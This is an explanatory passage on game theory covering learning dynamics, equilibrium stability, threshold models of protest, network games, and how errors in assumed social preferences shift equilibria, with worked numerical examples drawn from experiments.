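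Another response is to aim for a correlated equilibrium, which usually relies on a mediator's advice. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell described regret matching, an uncoupled rule that needs no mediator. Each player considers how much better she would have done by choosing a different action every time she chose her latest one. The greater this regret, the more likely she is to switch to that other action. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the action combinations they play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game.

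In Shapley's game, such frequencies can be better for both players than the Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of the six combinations in the chase, each with probability 1/6, and tells each guest only their own colour. The conformist, if told "blue", knows that the trendsetter is equally likely to be in blue or red, so he can't do better than wearing blue. The same reasoning applies to the trendsetter. Each succeeds half the time, compared with a third in the Nash equilibrium. But regret matching guarantees only that the frequencies approach this set, and the players may keep changing their actions indefinitely.

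### Could any fixed rule always work?

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether a rule without randomness could work if it took account of everyone's utilities. Milionis and colleagues proved that, in a strict sense of "work", no continuous rule without randomness or memory works in every game. Their proof uses this game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens devised in 1986:

| | First | Second | Third |
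|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Second** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Third** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, including those where both players choose their first strategy or both choose their second. Each of the six shares a row or column with the next, and the mixtures between neighbours are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed six-sided loop.

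The set of all strategy combinations has no hole, but the loop does. A continuous rule moves the set without tearing it, so it cannot draw the whole set onto the loop, which would require opening a hole. There must therefore be some starting points that the rule does not draw onto the loop.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this result is narrow. The theorem requires play to close in on the loop as a whole and treat all its points alike. If every starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and always moving straight towards it works in every game. The game is also exceptional because it depends on exact ties between utilities. In games without such ties, which Biggar and colleagues call non-degenerate, the straight-line rule meets the strict requirement too if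 play slows to a halt at the other equilibria. They also describe a second family of rules for these games, under which the equilibrium that play reaches depends on where it starts.

Part of the original result survives small changes to the utilities. Suppose we count every ε-equilibrium as a success and require that play can linger at all of them and nowhere else. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found that this is impossible in their game for ε up to about 0.09, and in all games close enough to it for smaller ε. The approximate equilibria form a thick ring that still has a hole.

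The steps of the convergent rules are probably hard to compute. To move straight towards an equilibrium, the players must already know where it is. Biggar and colleagues show that even one step of the rule makes an equilibrium easy to find, because the step defines a line and there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If every step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too, and most computer scientists believe that it is not. The second family has a similar problem, since an easy way to compute its steps would give a fast randomized method for solving NP-hard problems.

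Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule. This is hard to prove because a rule with easily computed steps might need an astronomical number of them, so easy steps alone would not make equilibria easy to find. They have proved the weaker result that no rule can have both easily computed steps and an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium, unless two classes of problems that most experts think are different are in fact the same. The conjecture hardly matters for real players in small games, where anyone who knows the utilities can calculate the equilibria and finding out the utilities is the harder problem.

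### Cycles in the laboratory

Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins tested whether people's behaviour really depends on the stability of an equilibrium. In an experiment published in 2014, groups of eight people played versions of rock–paper–scissors in which each person earned the average payoff against the whole group. The payoffs in two of the versions were:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
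|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36 or 60 | 24 or 0 | 66 in both |
| **Paper** | 96 or 72 | 36 or 60 | 30 in both |
| **Scissors** | 24 or 0 | 96 or 72 | 36 or 60 |

The first number in each cell is for the stable version and the second is for the unstable one. Both versions have the same single equilibrium, in which a quarter of the group plays rock, a quarter plays paper and half play scissors, and the average payoff is 48. Nash's theory therefore makes the same prediction for both.

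A mixed equilibrium can attract play here, unlike in the coat game, because everyone belongs to the same population, so the payoff to rock changes when more people play rock. In the stable version, a tie pays only 36, which discourages people from crowding onto one action. In the unstable version, a tie pays 60, more than the equilibrium average, so people lose less by crowding and swings tend to grow. A third version was also unstable, but its payoffs reversed which action beats which.

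The group went through clear cycles when people could change their actions continuously but only slowly, and could see their current profit opportunities on screen. The size and direction of the swings fitted standard learning models. When people could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent, as in earlier experiments. Overall, average behaviour was fairly close to the equilibrium, even while the group circled it.

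An earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2010, used a game in which cycling should change the averages as well. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, which earned 90 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself. The other three actions earned 20 against Dumb. Against one another, they earned 120 for a win, 90 for a tie and 0 for a loss in the unstable version, and 150, 60 and 0 in the stable one. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time in both versions. But if play in the unstable version drifts into a large cycle, one of the other actions always does better than Dumb, and learning theory predicts that players will stop choosing Dumb.

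People played Dumb less often, and were further from equilibrium, when the game was unstable and the stakes were high. The learning models predicted that they would never play it, but they still played it far more often than that, so the models predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

### When more altruism makes everyone poorer

An equilibrium can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another, so Milchtaich proposed a test that uses only incentives. In this test, players who all use one strategy switch, one at a time, to a similar strategy. The original strategy is statically stable if, for every similar strategy, switching makes the players worse off on average. It is "definitely unstable" if, for every similar strategy, switching makes them better off on average.

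*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) applies this test to groups of interchangeable players who all put the same weight on one another's payoffs. When the equilibrium strategy changes gradually as this weight rises, everyone's material payoff rises if the strategy is statically stable throughout and falls if it is definitely unstable throughout.

One of his examples is a large population in which each person has £1 and decides how much to contribute to a public good. Suppose that an average contribution of *y* pounds is worth *y* + *y*² to each person, so an extra pound per head is worth 1 + 2*y*. People put a weight *r* on this social benefit and 1 − *r* on their own cost. They are indifferent about contributing when

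*r*(1 + 2*y*) = 1 − *r*

This gives an equilibrium with *y* = 0.25 when *r* = 0.4 and *y* ≈ 0.11 when *r* = 0.45. More altruism more than halves contributions and reduces each person's net gain from the scheme from about 6p to about 1p.

The equilibrium at an average contribution of 0.25 is unstable because if the average rises slightly, an extra pound does more good and everyone wants to give more. There are also stable equilibria where everyone gives everything or everyone gives nothing, and 0.25 is the tipping point between them. The paradox is less gloomy than it sounds, at least in this example, because greater altruism lowers the tipping point and so makes it easier to reach the equilibrium where everyone gives everything.

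If each extra pound instead does less good than the one before, the equilibrium is stable and altruism has its expected effect. Suppose an average contribution of *y* is worth 4*y* − *y*². Raising *r* from 0.25 to 0.28 then increases the average contribution from 50p to about 71p and each person's net gain from £1.25 to about £1.63.

Milchtaich also gives a version of rock–paper–scissors in which the only equilibrium is definitely unstable. At that equilibrium, each player's material payoff falls from about −0.411 when both are selfish to about −0.422 when each puts a weight of 0.25 on the other's payoff. But players who adjust their strategies may well cycle instead of staying at the equilibrium, and the theorem does not cover how altruism affects their payoffs in that case.

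Static stability is harder to apply when players have different roles or values, because the test then adds one player's gain to another's loss. Milchtaich (2017) acknowledges in *Static Stability in Games Part II* that this requires a common scale for utilities and suggests that money may sometimes provide one. In finite games with two distinct players, only strict equilibria pass the test.

Static and dynamic stability can differ, so the paradox can occur even when play settles at an equilibrium. Milchtaich found games with three actions in which replicator dynamics lead nearby play back to the equilibrium, but a small increase in everyone's altruism lowers everyone's material payoff.

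## Can differences between players make an equilibrium more stable?

In several earlier examples, putting players with different values together removed a pure equilibrium or kept play cycling. But differences can also make an equilibrium more stable, because a small disturbance then changes the choices of only a few players. When players are nearly alike, they all switch at about the same point, so the same disturbance can grow into a large one.

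### Thresholds

Suppose a large population is deciding whether to protest. Each person joins if the share already protesting exceeds their threshold, which depends on how much they care about the cause and how much they fear arrest. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) developed this model from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. If a share *f* is protesting now, the share in the next round is *F*(*f*), the fraction of people whose thresholds are below *f*. In equilibrium *F*(*f*) = *f*, so nobody wants to join or leave.

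Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.2, there are three equilibria, in which about 0.7%, 50% and 99.3% of people protest. The middle one is unstable. If 51% protest, the share rises to about 52%, 54% and 58% in the next rounds and keeps climbing to 99.3%. If 49% protest, the share falls to 0.7%. With σ = 0.5, only the equilibrium at 50% remains, and it is stable. If 60% protest, the share falls to about 58%, 56% and 55% in the next rounds and continues towards 50%.

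A small disturbance *d* near an equilibrium becomes roughly *F*′(*f*)·*d* in the next round, where *F*′(*f*) is the slope of *F*. It shrinks if the slope is below 1 and grows if the slope is above 1. For the bell curve, the slope at 0.5 is

*F*′(0.5) = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

which is 2 when σ = 0.2 and 0.8 when σ = 0.5. In the first case, one extra percentage point of protesters persuades another two points to protest. The critical value of σ is about 0.4.

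The slope at 0.5 also determines how many equilibria there are. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so if the slope is below 1 at 0.5, it is below 1 everywhere. *F*(*f*) − *f* then falls as *f* rises and can equal zero only once. If the slope at 0.5 is above 1, *F*(*f*) is greater than *f* just above 0.5. But it is less than *f* at *f* = 1, because some people never protest, so there is another equilibrium in between. By symmetry, there is a third below 0.5.

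### What kind of variety helps?

Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (1999), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, found a similar pattern in a model of a whole economy. Each person chooses at birth whether to work in farming or manufacturing for life. Manufacturing is more productive when more people work in it, and some people are better at it than others. If people are similar enough, there are several steady states, and expecting others to enter manufacturing can make it worthwhile to enter. If they differ enough, there is only one steady state, and the economy approaches it from any starting point. The result for people who differ enough assumes that some people would choose manufacturing even if nobody else did, and that others would never choose it.

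In *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, Ciccone and Costain (2004) argue that such results apply mainly to choices between two options. Suppose people instead choose how many hours to work, and a person with productivity *z* responds to other people's hours in proportion to *z*². If half the population has *z* = 0.5 and half has *z* = 1.5, average productivity is 1, but the average of *z*² is 1.25, so the population responds 25% more strongly than if everyone had *z* = 1. Ciccone and Costain give an example of this kind in which greater variety creates several equilibria.

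Even with two options, a wide spread of thresholds may not guarantee a single equilibrium. If half the protesters have thresholds very close to 5% and the other half have thresholds very close to 95%, the standard deviation is about 0.45, which would guarantee a single equilibrium if the thresholds followed a bell curve. But this polarised population has three stable equilibria, in which almost nobody, half the population or almost everyone protests, because the people within each half are too similar to one another.

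### Small private differences

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that very small differences between players can also leave only one equilibrium if the differences are private. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed the idea and applied it to currency crises.

Suppose two people are each deciding whether to protest. Staying home is worth 0. Protesting is worth *p* − *t*, where *p* is the probability that the other person protests and *t* is one's own threshold. If both know that both thresholds are 0.3, there are two strict equilibria, one in which both protest and one in which neither does.

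Now suppose each threshold is a common value plus a small private difference. Each person knows only their own threshold, and the common value could lie anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1. Anyone with a threshold above 1 stays at home. A person with a threshold of 0.99 thinks there is a nearly even chance that the other person's threshold is above 1. She therefore thinks the probability that the other will protest is not much above 1/2, which is too low for her, so she stays at home. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly lower threshold, and so on down to 0.5. A matching argument works upwards from people with thresholds below 0, who always protest. In the only equilibrium, people protest if their threshold is below 0.5, so two people with thresholds near 0.3 both protest.

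Morris and Shin connected this result with the one for large differences. Both depend on how quickly a person's estimate of their own place in the population changes with their threshold. With small private differences, the estimate barely changes, because everyone thinks they are near the middle whatever their threshold. In the large population, a person with threshold *t* knows that a share *F*(*t*) have lower thresholds, and this share changes slowly only if thresholds are well spread out. The private differences may not help if accurate public information reveals the common value, because people can then use that information to coordinate.

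### Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium

As well as his existence theorem for continuous choices, J. B. Rosen's 1965 paper gave a condition for there to be only one equilibrium. Let *x* be a list of everyone's choices, and let *g*(*x*) be the list of their marginal utilities, which measure how fast each player's utility rises with that player's own choice. Each marginal utility may first be multiplied by a fixed positive weight. Rosen's condition, called diagonal strict concavity, is that for some such weights and any two different lists *x* and *x*′,

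(*x* − *x*′)·(*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)) < 0

This means that when the players move in some direction, their incentives to move further that way weaken overall. If *x* and *x*′ were both equilibria, nobody at *x* would gain by moving towards *x*′, and nobody at *x*′ would gain by moving towards *x*. Adding up the corresponding inequalities would make the expression at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

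Suppose Ann and Bob each have an ideal amount to spend on their gardens and lose utility equal to the square of the difference between their actual and ideal spending. Ann's ideal rises by *k*₁ pounds for every extra pound Bob spends, and Bob's rises by *k*₂ pounds for every extra pound Ann spends. Rosen's condition then holds whenever *k*₁*k*₂ < 1. If Ann is competitive, with *k*₁ = 1.5, and Bob is less so, with *k*₂ = 0.5, the product is 0.75 and there is one equilibrium. If both were as competitive as Ann, the product would be 2.25 and the condition would fail. If one wants to spend more when the other does, and the other wants to spend less, the product is negative and the condition always holds.

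Rosen also showed that, under a slightly stronger condition, players who gradually move in whichever direction raises their own utility reach the equilibrium from any starting point. Milchtaich's two players, who converged only when they adjusted gradually, are an example.

The condition requires each player's utility to be concave in that player's own choice, and to depend on that choice strongly enough compared with the effects of other players' choices. Players' utilities don't need a common scale, because the weights can be any positive numbers. The coat game with two colours narrowly fails the condition, because each player's expected utility is linear in their own probability of wearing blue, and with equal weights Rosen's expression is exactly zero. This is why the players kept circling their equilibrium under replicator dynamics.

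### Definite choices that look random

Van Damme asked why players in a mixed equilibrium would bother to randomise with the right probabilities. In 1973, John Harsanyi suggested that people's utilities vary slightly in ways that only they can see, and that these variations determine their choices. This answer is now known as purification.

In the game between the smuggler and the coast patrol, the patrol rests with probability 1/4 and the smuggler goes out with probability 1/2. Suppose each day the patrol gets a small bonus from resting and the smuggler gets one from going out. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and only the player who gets it knows its size. In equilibrium, the patrol rests when its bonus is above about 0.05, and the smuggler goes out when hers is above about −0.005. Each player almost always has a definite preference, and neither chooses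 at random. An outsider sees no pattern in their choices, only that the patrol rests on about 25.1% of days and the smuggler goes out on about 52.5%. If the bonuses are ten times smaller, these figures become 25.0% and 50.2%.

Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like this one as the private variations shrink. The variations must stay private because a smuggler who could see the patrol's bonus would go out only when the patrol was resting. His theorem doesn't explain how the patrol would come to use a cutoff of 0.05.

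Jeffrey Ely and William Sandholm studied this adjustment in 2005. In their model, members of large populations have lasting differences in taste and occasionally switch to whichever action suits them best at the time. Ely and Sandholm showed that one can predict the share of people choosing each action without tracking who chose it.

Suppose a population of conformists meets a population of individualists, and each person has a private bonus for wearing blue, spread evenly between −ε and ε. Let *a* and *b* be the distances of the two groups' blue shares from one half. Close to the equilibrium,

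- d*a*/d*t* = (2/ε)*b* − *a*
- d*b*/d*t* = −(2/ε)*a* − *b*

The −*a* and −*b* terms make the shares spiral inwards, so the equilibrium is stable however small the differences are. (With identical tastes, the shares would also converge under gradual best-response adjustment, but everyone would be indifferent at the equilibrium.) If both populations are conformists, the second equation has +(2/ε)*a* instead. The equilibrium at one half is then unstable when ε is below 2 and stable when ε is above 2, so it takes large differences to stabilise it, as with the protesters. Matching is worth at most 2 more than failing to match, so when ε is above 2 some people prefer their favourite colour whatever the others wear.

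*Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2021) points out that tracking just the overall share of people choosing each action works only for some games and adjustment rules. Its more general model tracks which types of people choose which actions. The paper shows that in games with a potential function, a stable equilibrium remains stable when people have lasting differences in taste.

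### One person in a hundred

Differences between players can also make the outcome fragile. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will riot if one person already is, another if two are, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. A reporter might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

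In the original crowd, each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so the crowd is on the borderline of the slope condition. Changing one person's threshold adds a second equilibrium, in which only one person riots, and the riot stops growing there. Everyone rioting is still an equilibrium, and the crowd would have reached it if two people had started.

More variety can also change the outcome suddenly. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. If nobody has joined at the start and the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the process stops after about 4% of people have joined. With a standard deviation of 13 points, enough people have low thresholds to keep the process going, and almost everyone joins.

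Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that such outcomes become less fragile if individuals are slightly unpredictable. In their simulations, the chance that a person joins rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches and passes that person's threshold, and people can also leave. At one of their noise levels, Granovetter's crowd with a single rioter would average about four rioters in the next round, so the missing threshold would matter much less.

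### Networks of people who want different things

The people in these crowds all respond to the same total. In a network, people respond only to their neighbours, so different choices can persist side by side.

*Heterogeneous Network Games* (Hernández, Muñoz-Herrera and Sánchez, 2011) models people who want to make the same choice as their neighbours but have different favourites, such as co-authors choosing software. Suppose a person gets 3 points for using their favourite program, plus 3 for each neighbour who uses it, and 2 points for using the other program, plus 2 for each neighbour who uses that. Someone with four neighbours keeps their favourite if two of them use it, because it is worth 9 points and the other program is worth 6. If only one neighbour uses it, they switch, because their favourite is worth 6 points and the other program is worth 8. Two close-knit groups can therefore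 keep different programs even if there are some links between them.

Everybody using the same program is also an equilibrium. To see which equilibria were likely to last, Hernández and colleagues let pairs of neighbours occasionally change their choices at random. In most of the stable outcomes, people used both programs and at least one person used the one they liked less. These outcomes generally had the lowest total payoff. Morris showed in *Contagion* that a mixture can also last among people with identical tastes, as long as the two actions are equally good and the network doesn't spread out too quickly from any one person.

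Players settle less easily when some want to match their neighbours (conformists) and others want to differ (rebels). *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, 2019) shows that a potential function exists if all players are of the same kind, even if their thresholds differ, but that a single link between the two kinds rules one out. A pure equilibrium still exists if the conformists are sufficiently connected to one another. Cao and colleagues show that it is enough for at least half of each conformist's neighbours to be either conformists or stubborn people who always wear blue. All the conformists can then wear blue whatever the rebels do, and the rebels can settle on stable choices in response.

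Cao and colleagues prove that a large random network with few links per person almost certainly has no pure equilibrium. Such a network will contain a rebel with three neighbours: one who always wears blue, one who always wears red, and a conformist with no other neighbours. The two stubborn people cancel out, which leaves the rebel and the conformist playing the coat game. If both stubborn people wore red, the rebel would wear blue and the conformist would copy the rebel. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026), which studies choices among more than two actions, also notes that fixed players can stabilise conflicts or intensify them.

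Two people who keep changing coats hardly affect the overall share in blue, so Cao and colleagues also approximated how the shares change over time. They found that the shares can cycle only if the number of links between conformists and rebels is more than twice the square root of the number of links among conformists times the number among rebels. With 400 links among conformists and 100 among rebels, for example, there would have to be more than 400 between the groups.

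Above that level, the shares can either cycle or settle at a lasting mixture in which both groups wear both colours. Links among conformists amplify a change in fashion, and links among rebels dampen it. When such a mixture is possible, it is stable if rebels have a larger proportion of their own kind among their neighbours than conformists do. If conformists have the larger proportion, the shares cycle.

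If people can see only a random sample of their neighbours' choices, they may keep switching their own, but Cao and colleagues show that the long-run frequencies still settle to the same values from any starting point. They also simulated a prisoner's dilemma on real social networks from 13 schools, using students' reported prosociality to set how altruistic each player was. In the only three networks that contained both conformists and rebels, the share of students who cooperated settled close to the combined share of conformists and committed cooperators.

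## What if the payoffs used in the calculation are not the players' real utilities?

An analyst who knows only the material payoffs has to guess the players' utilities, and the simplest guess is that utility equals money. This assumption does little harm in some games but gives the wrong equilibrium in others. The analyst can then mispredict the behaviour even of a player whose utility they guessed correctly.

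### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say £20. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers as little as possible.

Real proposers offer much more. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard and colleagues, 2021) combines 96 results from ultimatum games, in which the average offer was about 41.5% of the money. Across experiments, responders refuse roughly one offer in six, and they refuse small offers most often. These refusals don't fit a Nash equilibrium between selfish players, because a selfish responder never gains by turning down money they are actually offered. The offers alone could fit one, since offering half is a best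 response to someone who plans to refuse anything less.

Envy can explain the refusals. If the pie is worth 1, a responder who accepts a share *s* below one half is 1 − 2*s* behind, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) and refusing is worth 0. She therefore refuses any share below

α/(1 + 2α)

This is a quarter if α is 0.5, a third if α is 1 and four ninths if α is 4. She accepts an equal split however envious she is.

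Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Suppose a selfish proposer with £20 to divide faces a random responder from this population. If he offers almost nothing, 30% accept and he expects about £6. Offering a quarter gives him a 60% chance of keeping £15, or £9 on average. Offering a third gives him a 90% chance of keeping £13.33, or £12 on average, which is the most he can expect. An analyst who assumed that everyone was selfish would wrongly predict an offer of almost nothing, despite being right about this proposer's utility.

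Adding Fehr and Schmidt's assumed guilt weights gives an average offer of about 43%, close to the real figure. They chose the weights to fit this kind of experiment, so the match is not independent evidence. The refusals fit less well, because the same calculation implies that responders refuse only about 3% of offers.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, ask whether refusals come from feelings about the other player or from a sense of right and wrong. In their model, people choose an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before they know which role they will have. Besides envy, they may put a weight κ on what they would get if the other person followed the same plan as they do, which leaves a weight of 1 − κ on what they really get. If utility is proportional to money, the smallest acceptable share becomes

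α/(1 − κ + 2α)

provided that it is no larger than the share the person would offer. Without envy, the minimum is zero for any κ below 1. With α = 1, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 raises the minimum from a third to two fifths, because the money she gives up by refusing now counts for less. The paper concludes that "spite", its name for what is here called envy, is necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers, and that morality only amplifies it. But the model leaves out any wish to punish an unkind proposer, so it can't rule that out as the real motive.

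Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also estimated preference weights for 96 people, using data from an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. They found three types, with κ around 0.2 in each. About 29% were mildly envious (α = 0.13) and would give away nearly 40% of the money if the recipient could not refuse. Another 38% were more envious (α = 0.28) and would give nothing. The rest felt no envy and would accept any offer. So people who refuse low offers may be generous or selfish in other situations.

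The estimates do poorly as numerical predictions. They imply an average minimum acceptable offer of about 3% of the pie, whereas an earlier experiment found 33%. One likely reason is that van Leeuwen and Alger's participants chose between two fixed options without knowing their role, and 81% of them accepted even a split of 85 to 15. Weights estimated in that setting may be accurate there but still give the wrong equilibrium in an ordinary ultimatum game.

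### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, avoided guessing utilities. They had 140 students play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. Each student filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for every average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to follow their table, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. These tables are enough to find an equilibrium, because each one lists a student's best responses.

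About 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% were free riders, who never gave anything, 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern. With these proportions, about 65% of random groups contain at least one free rider. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition, one free rider is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium.

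The students also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round. Fischbacher and Gächter found in simulations that free riders explained little of this decline. Most of it happened because conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than they expect others to give. If everyone had matched the others exactly, contributions would have stayed at 8. If every student had followed the average table, each would have given about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token they expected from the others. Contributions would then have fallen towards 1.7 tokens and been stable there, because each extra token from others raises a student's own contribution by less than half a token. Differences between people mattered mainly in the last rounds, when real contributions kept falling but those of identical players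 would have levelled off.

The equilibrium calculated from money alone is therefore close to how the students were playing by the end, even though fewer than a quarter of them behaved like money-maximisers. It would not have helped predict the first round, when they gave away 40% of their tokens.

The tables did not perfectly predict what students gave either. In the ordinary rounds, students typically gave something between the amount in their table and the amount they expected others to give, so they were more cooperative than they had said they would be.

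### Do people keep the same weights from one game to the next?

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four different games. They measured envy by the smallest ultimatum offer a person would accept. To measure guilt, they let people choose between taking £20 while someone else got nothing and an equal payment for both. A person who finds £12 each just as good as the £20 has β = 0.4, since 20 − 20β = 12. The researchers could calculate both weights for 61 people, and then compared what each person should have done in other decisions with what they did:

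| Decision | People whose weights predict it | People who did it | People in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| Contribute nothing to a public good | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Cooperate when moving first in a prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| Defect after the other player has cooperated | 20 | 38 | 16 |

(The third prediction assumes that people know how guilt is distributed among the others.)

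In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals are close enough that the difference could be chance, but the predictions are wrong about which people make each choice. Of the 20 people who felt too little guilt to contribute to the public good, 13 contributed. Of the 17 who gave nothing, 10 felt enough guilt to contribute if they expected others to. In the last row, the predicted total is far too low, but people with little guilt did defect more often than everyone else (80% compared with 54%).

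Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives matter in different games, and that the same formula can reproduce the effects of each. The formula may be good enough for predicting how many people in a crowd will cooperate, but it is less useful for finding the equilibrium between two particular people, which depends on what those two want. The data also cast doubt on Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt, because 23 of the 61 people had a higher β than α. That assumption is why one free rider was so destructive in their model.

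Estimates from many studies vary widely too. The *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, puts the mean of α at 0.47, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.64, and the mean of β at 0.33, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with a mean α of 0.85. A responder with an α of 0.85 refuses offers below 31% of the pie, while one with an α of 0.47 refuses only those below 24%.

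I would also be wary of calculating an equilibrium for the average person. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players need a β of at least 0.4 for mutual cooperation. Two people with the mean β of 0.33 can only defect, but a population with that mean may contain many pairs who could cooperate.

### An error about Column changes what Row does

In a mixed equilibrium, as in the coat game, a mistake about one player's utility gives the wrong probabilities for the other. Suppose the money payoffs are:

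| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both players care only about money, Row plays up with probability 1/2, which leaves Column indifferent, and Column plays left with probability 1/5, which leaves Row indifferent.

Now suppose that Column has envy of α = 1 and no guilt. His utility is −4 at up-left, where he is 4 behind, and −1 at down-right, where he is 1 behind. It is still 1 in the other two cells. If Row plays up with probability *p*, his expected utilities are

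- from left: −4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 5*p*
- from right: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

These are equal when *p* = 2/7. Column still plays left with probability 1/5, because Row's utility hasn't changed. The change in Column's utility therefore affects only Row's behaviour. An observer who knew the money payoffs and saw Row playing up 29% of the time instead of 50% might well conclude that Row, rather than Column, had unusual tastes.

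If Row trusts the money calculation and keeps playing up half the time, Column always plays right, because left is worth −1.5 to him and right is worth 0. Row then earns 0.5 on average instead of the 0.8 she would get in either equilibrium.

For other levels of envy, Row's equilibrium probability is (1 + α)/(2 + 5α). With α = 0.01 it is about 0.493, so a tiny error moves the equilibrium only slightly. The same error has a much larger effect on Column's best response to a Row who plays up half the time. He would rather play right every time, although he gains only 0.003 by doing so. Whether the error matters depends on whether Column notices such a small gain.

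### How large an error can a strict equilibrium survive?

A strict equilibrium has a margin of safety. Suppose that, according to the calculated utilities, any player who deviates alone loses at least *m*, and that no calculated utility is wrong by more than δ. At worst, the equilibrium is worth δ less to a player than the analyst thought, and the deviation is worth δ more. The real loss from deviating is therefore at least

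*m* − 2δ

If δ is less than *m*/2, this is positive, so deviating still makes the player worse off and the equilibrium remains strict. The same is true of mixed deviations, since their utility is an average of the utilities of pure ones. Utilities have no common scale, so we should compare the errors in each player's utilities with half of that same player's smallest loss.

This argument depends only on the equilibrium outcome and the outcomes that one player can reach by deviating alone. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, *m* is 1, which gives the margin of 0.5 found earlier.

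An equilibrium may survive errors larger than the safe size, depending on their direction. If both players put a weight of 0.2 on each other's money, cooperating alone is worth 1 instead of 0, an error of twice the safe size. Mutual defection is still a strict equilibrium because it is now worth 1.2. It stops being an equilibrium once the weights exceed 1/4. If the players envy each other, the weights are negative, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium however strong the envy is.

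The argument does not rule out new equilibria. If both players have a β of 0.6, mutual defection is as strict an equilibrium as before, but mutual cooperation becomes one too. An analyst who correctly showed that mutual defection would remain an equilibrium could still be wrong about what the players would do.

If an equilibrium is not strict, *m* is zero, and the same calculation shows that no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating. The analyst has therefore found an ε-equilibrium of the real game, with ε = 2δ.

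### When the players are unsure too

So far, we have assumed that the analyst is wrong about the players' utilities but the players know them. If the players also have even very small doubts about one another, a strict equilibrium can disappear.

In an example based on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, two people with α = β = 0.6 play the prisoner's dilemma. Each is willing to cooperate only if at least 80% sure that the other will. There is a 1% chance that Row is selfish instead, which only she would know. If she isn't selfish, her phone automatically sends Column a message saying so. The phones then automatically confirm each message they receive, including confirmations, until a message gets lost, which happens to 1% of messages.

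If Column receives no message, either Row is selfish or the first message got lost. Row being selfish is slightly more likely, so he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she will defect, and he defects. If Row sends a message and gets no confirmation, her message is slightly more likely to have been lost than his reply. If her message was lost, Column has received nothing and will defect, so she defects as well. The same reasoning applies however many confirmations a player has received. Neither player ever cooperates, even though 99% of the time both feel enough guilt to do so and their phones have usually exchanged dozens of messages confirming it.

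In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris defined what it means for an equilibrium to be robust to incomplete information. They considered all games in which the players' utilities are almost certainly the ones assumed, and in which each player knows their own utilities when that is so. The original equilibrium is robust if every such game has an equilibrium in which people behave in nearly the same way.

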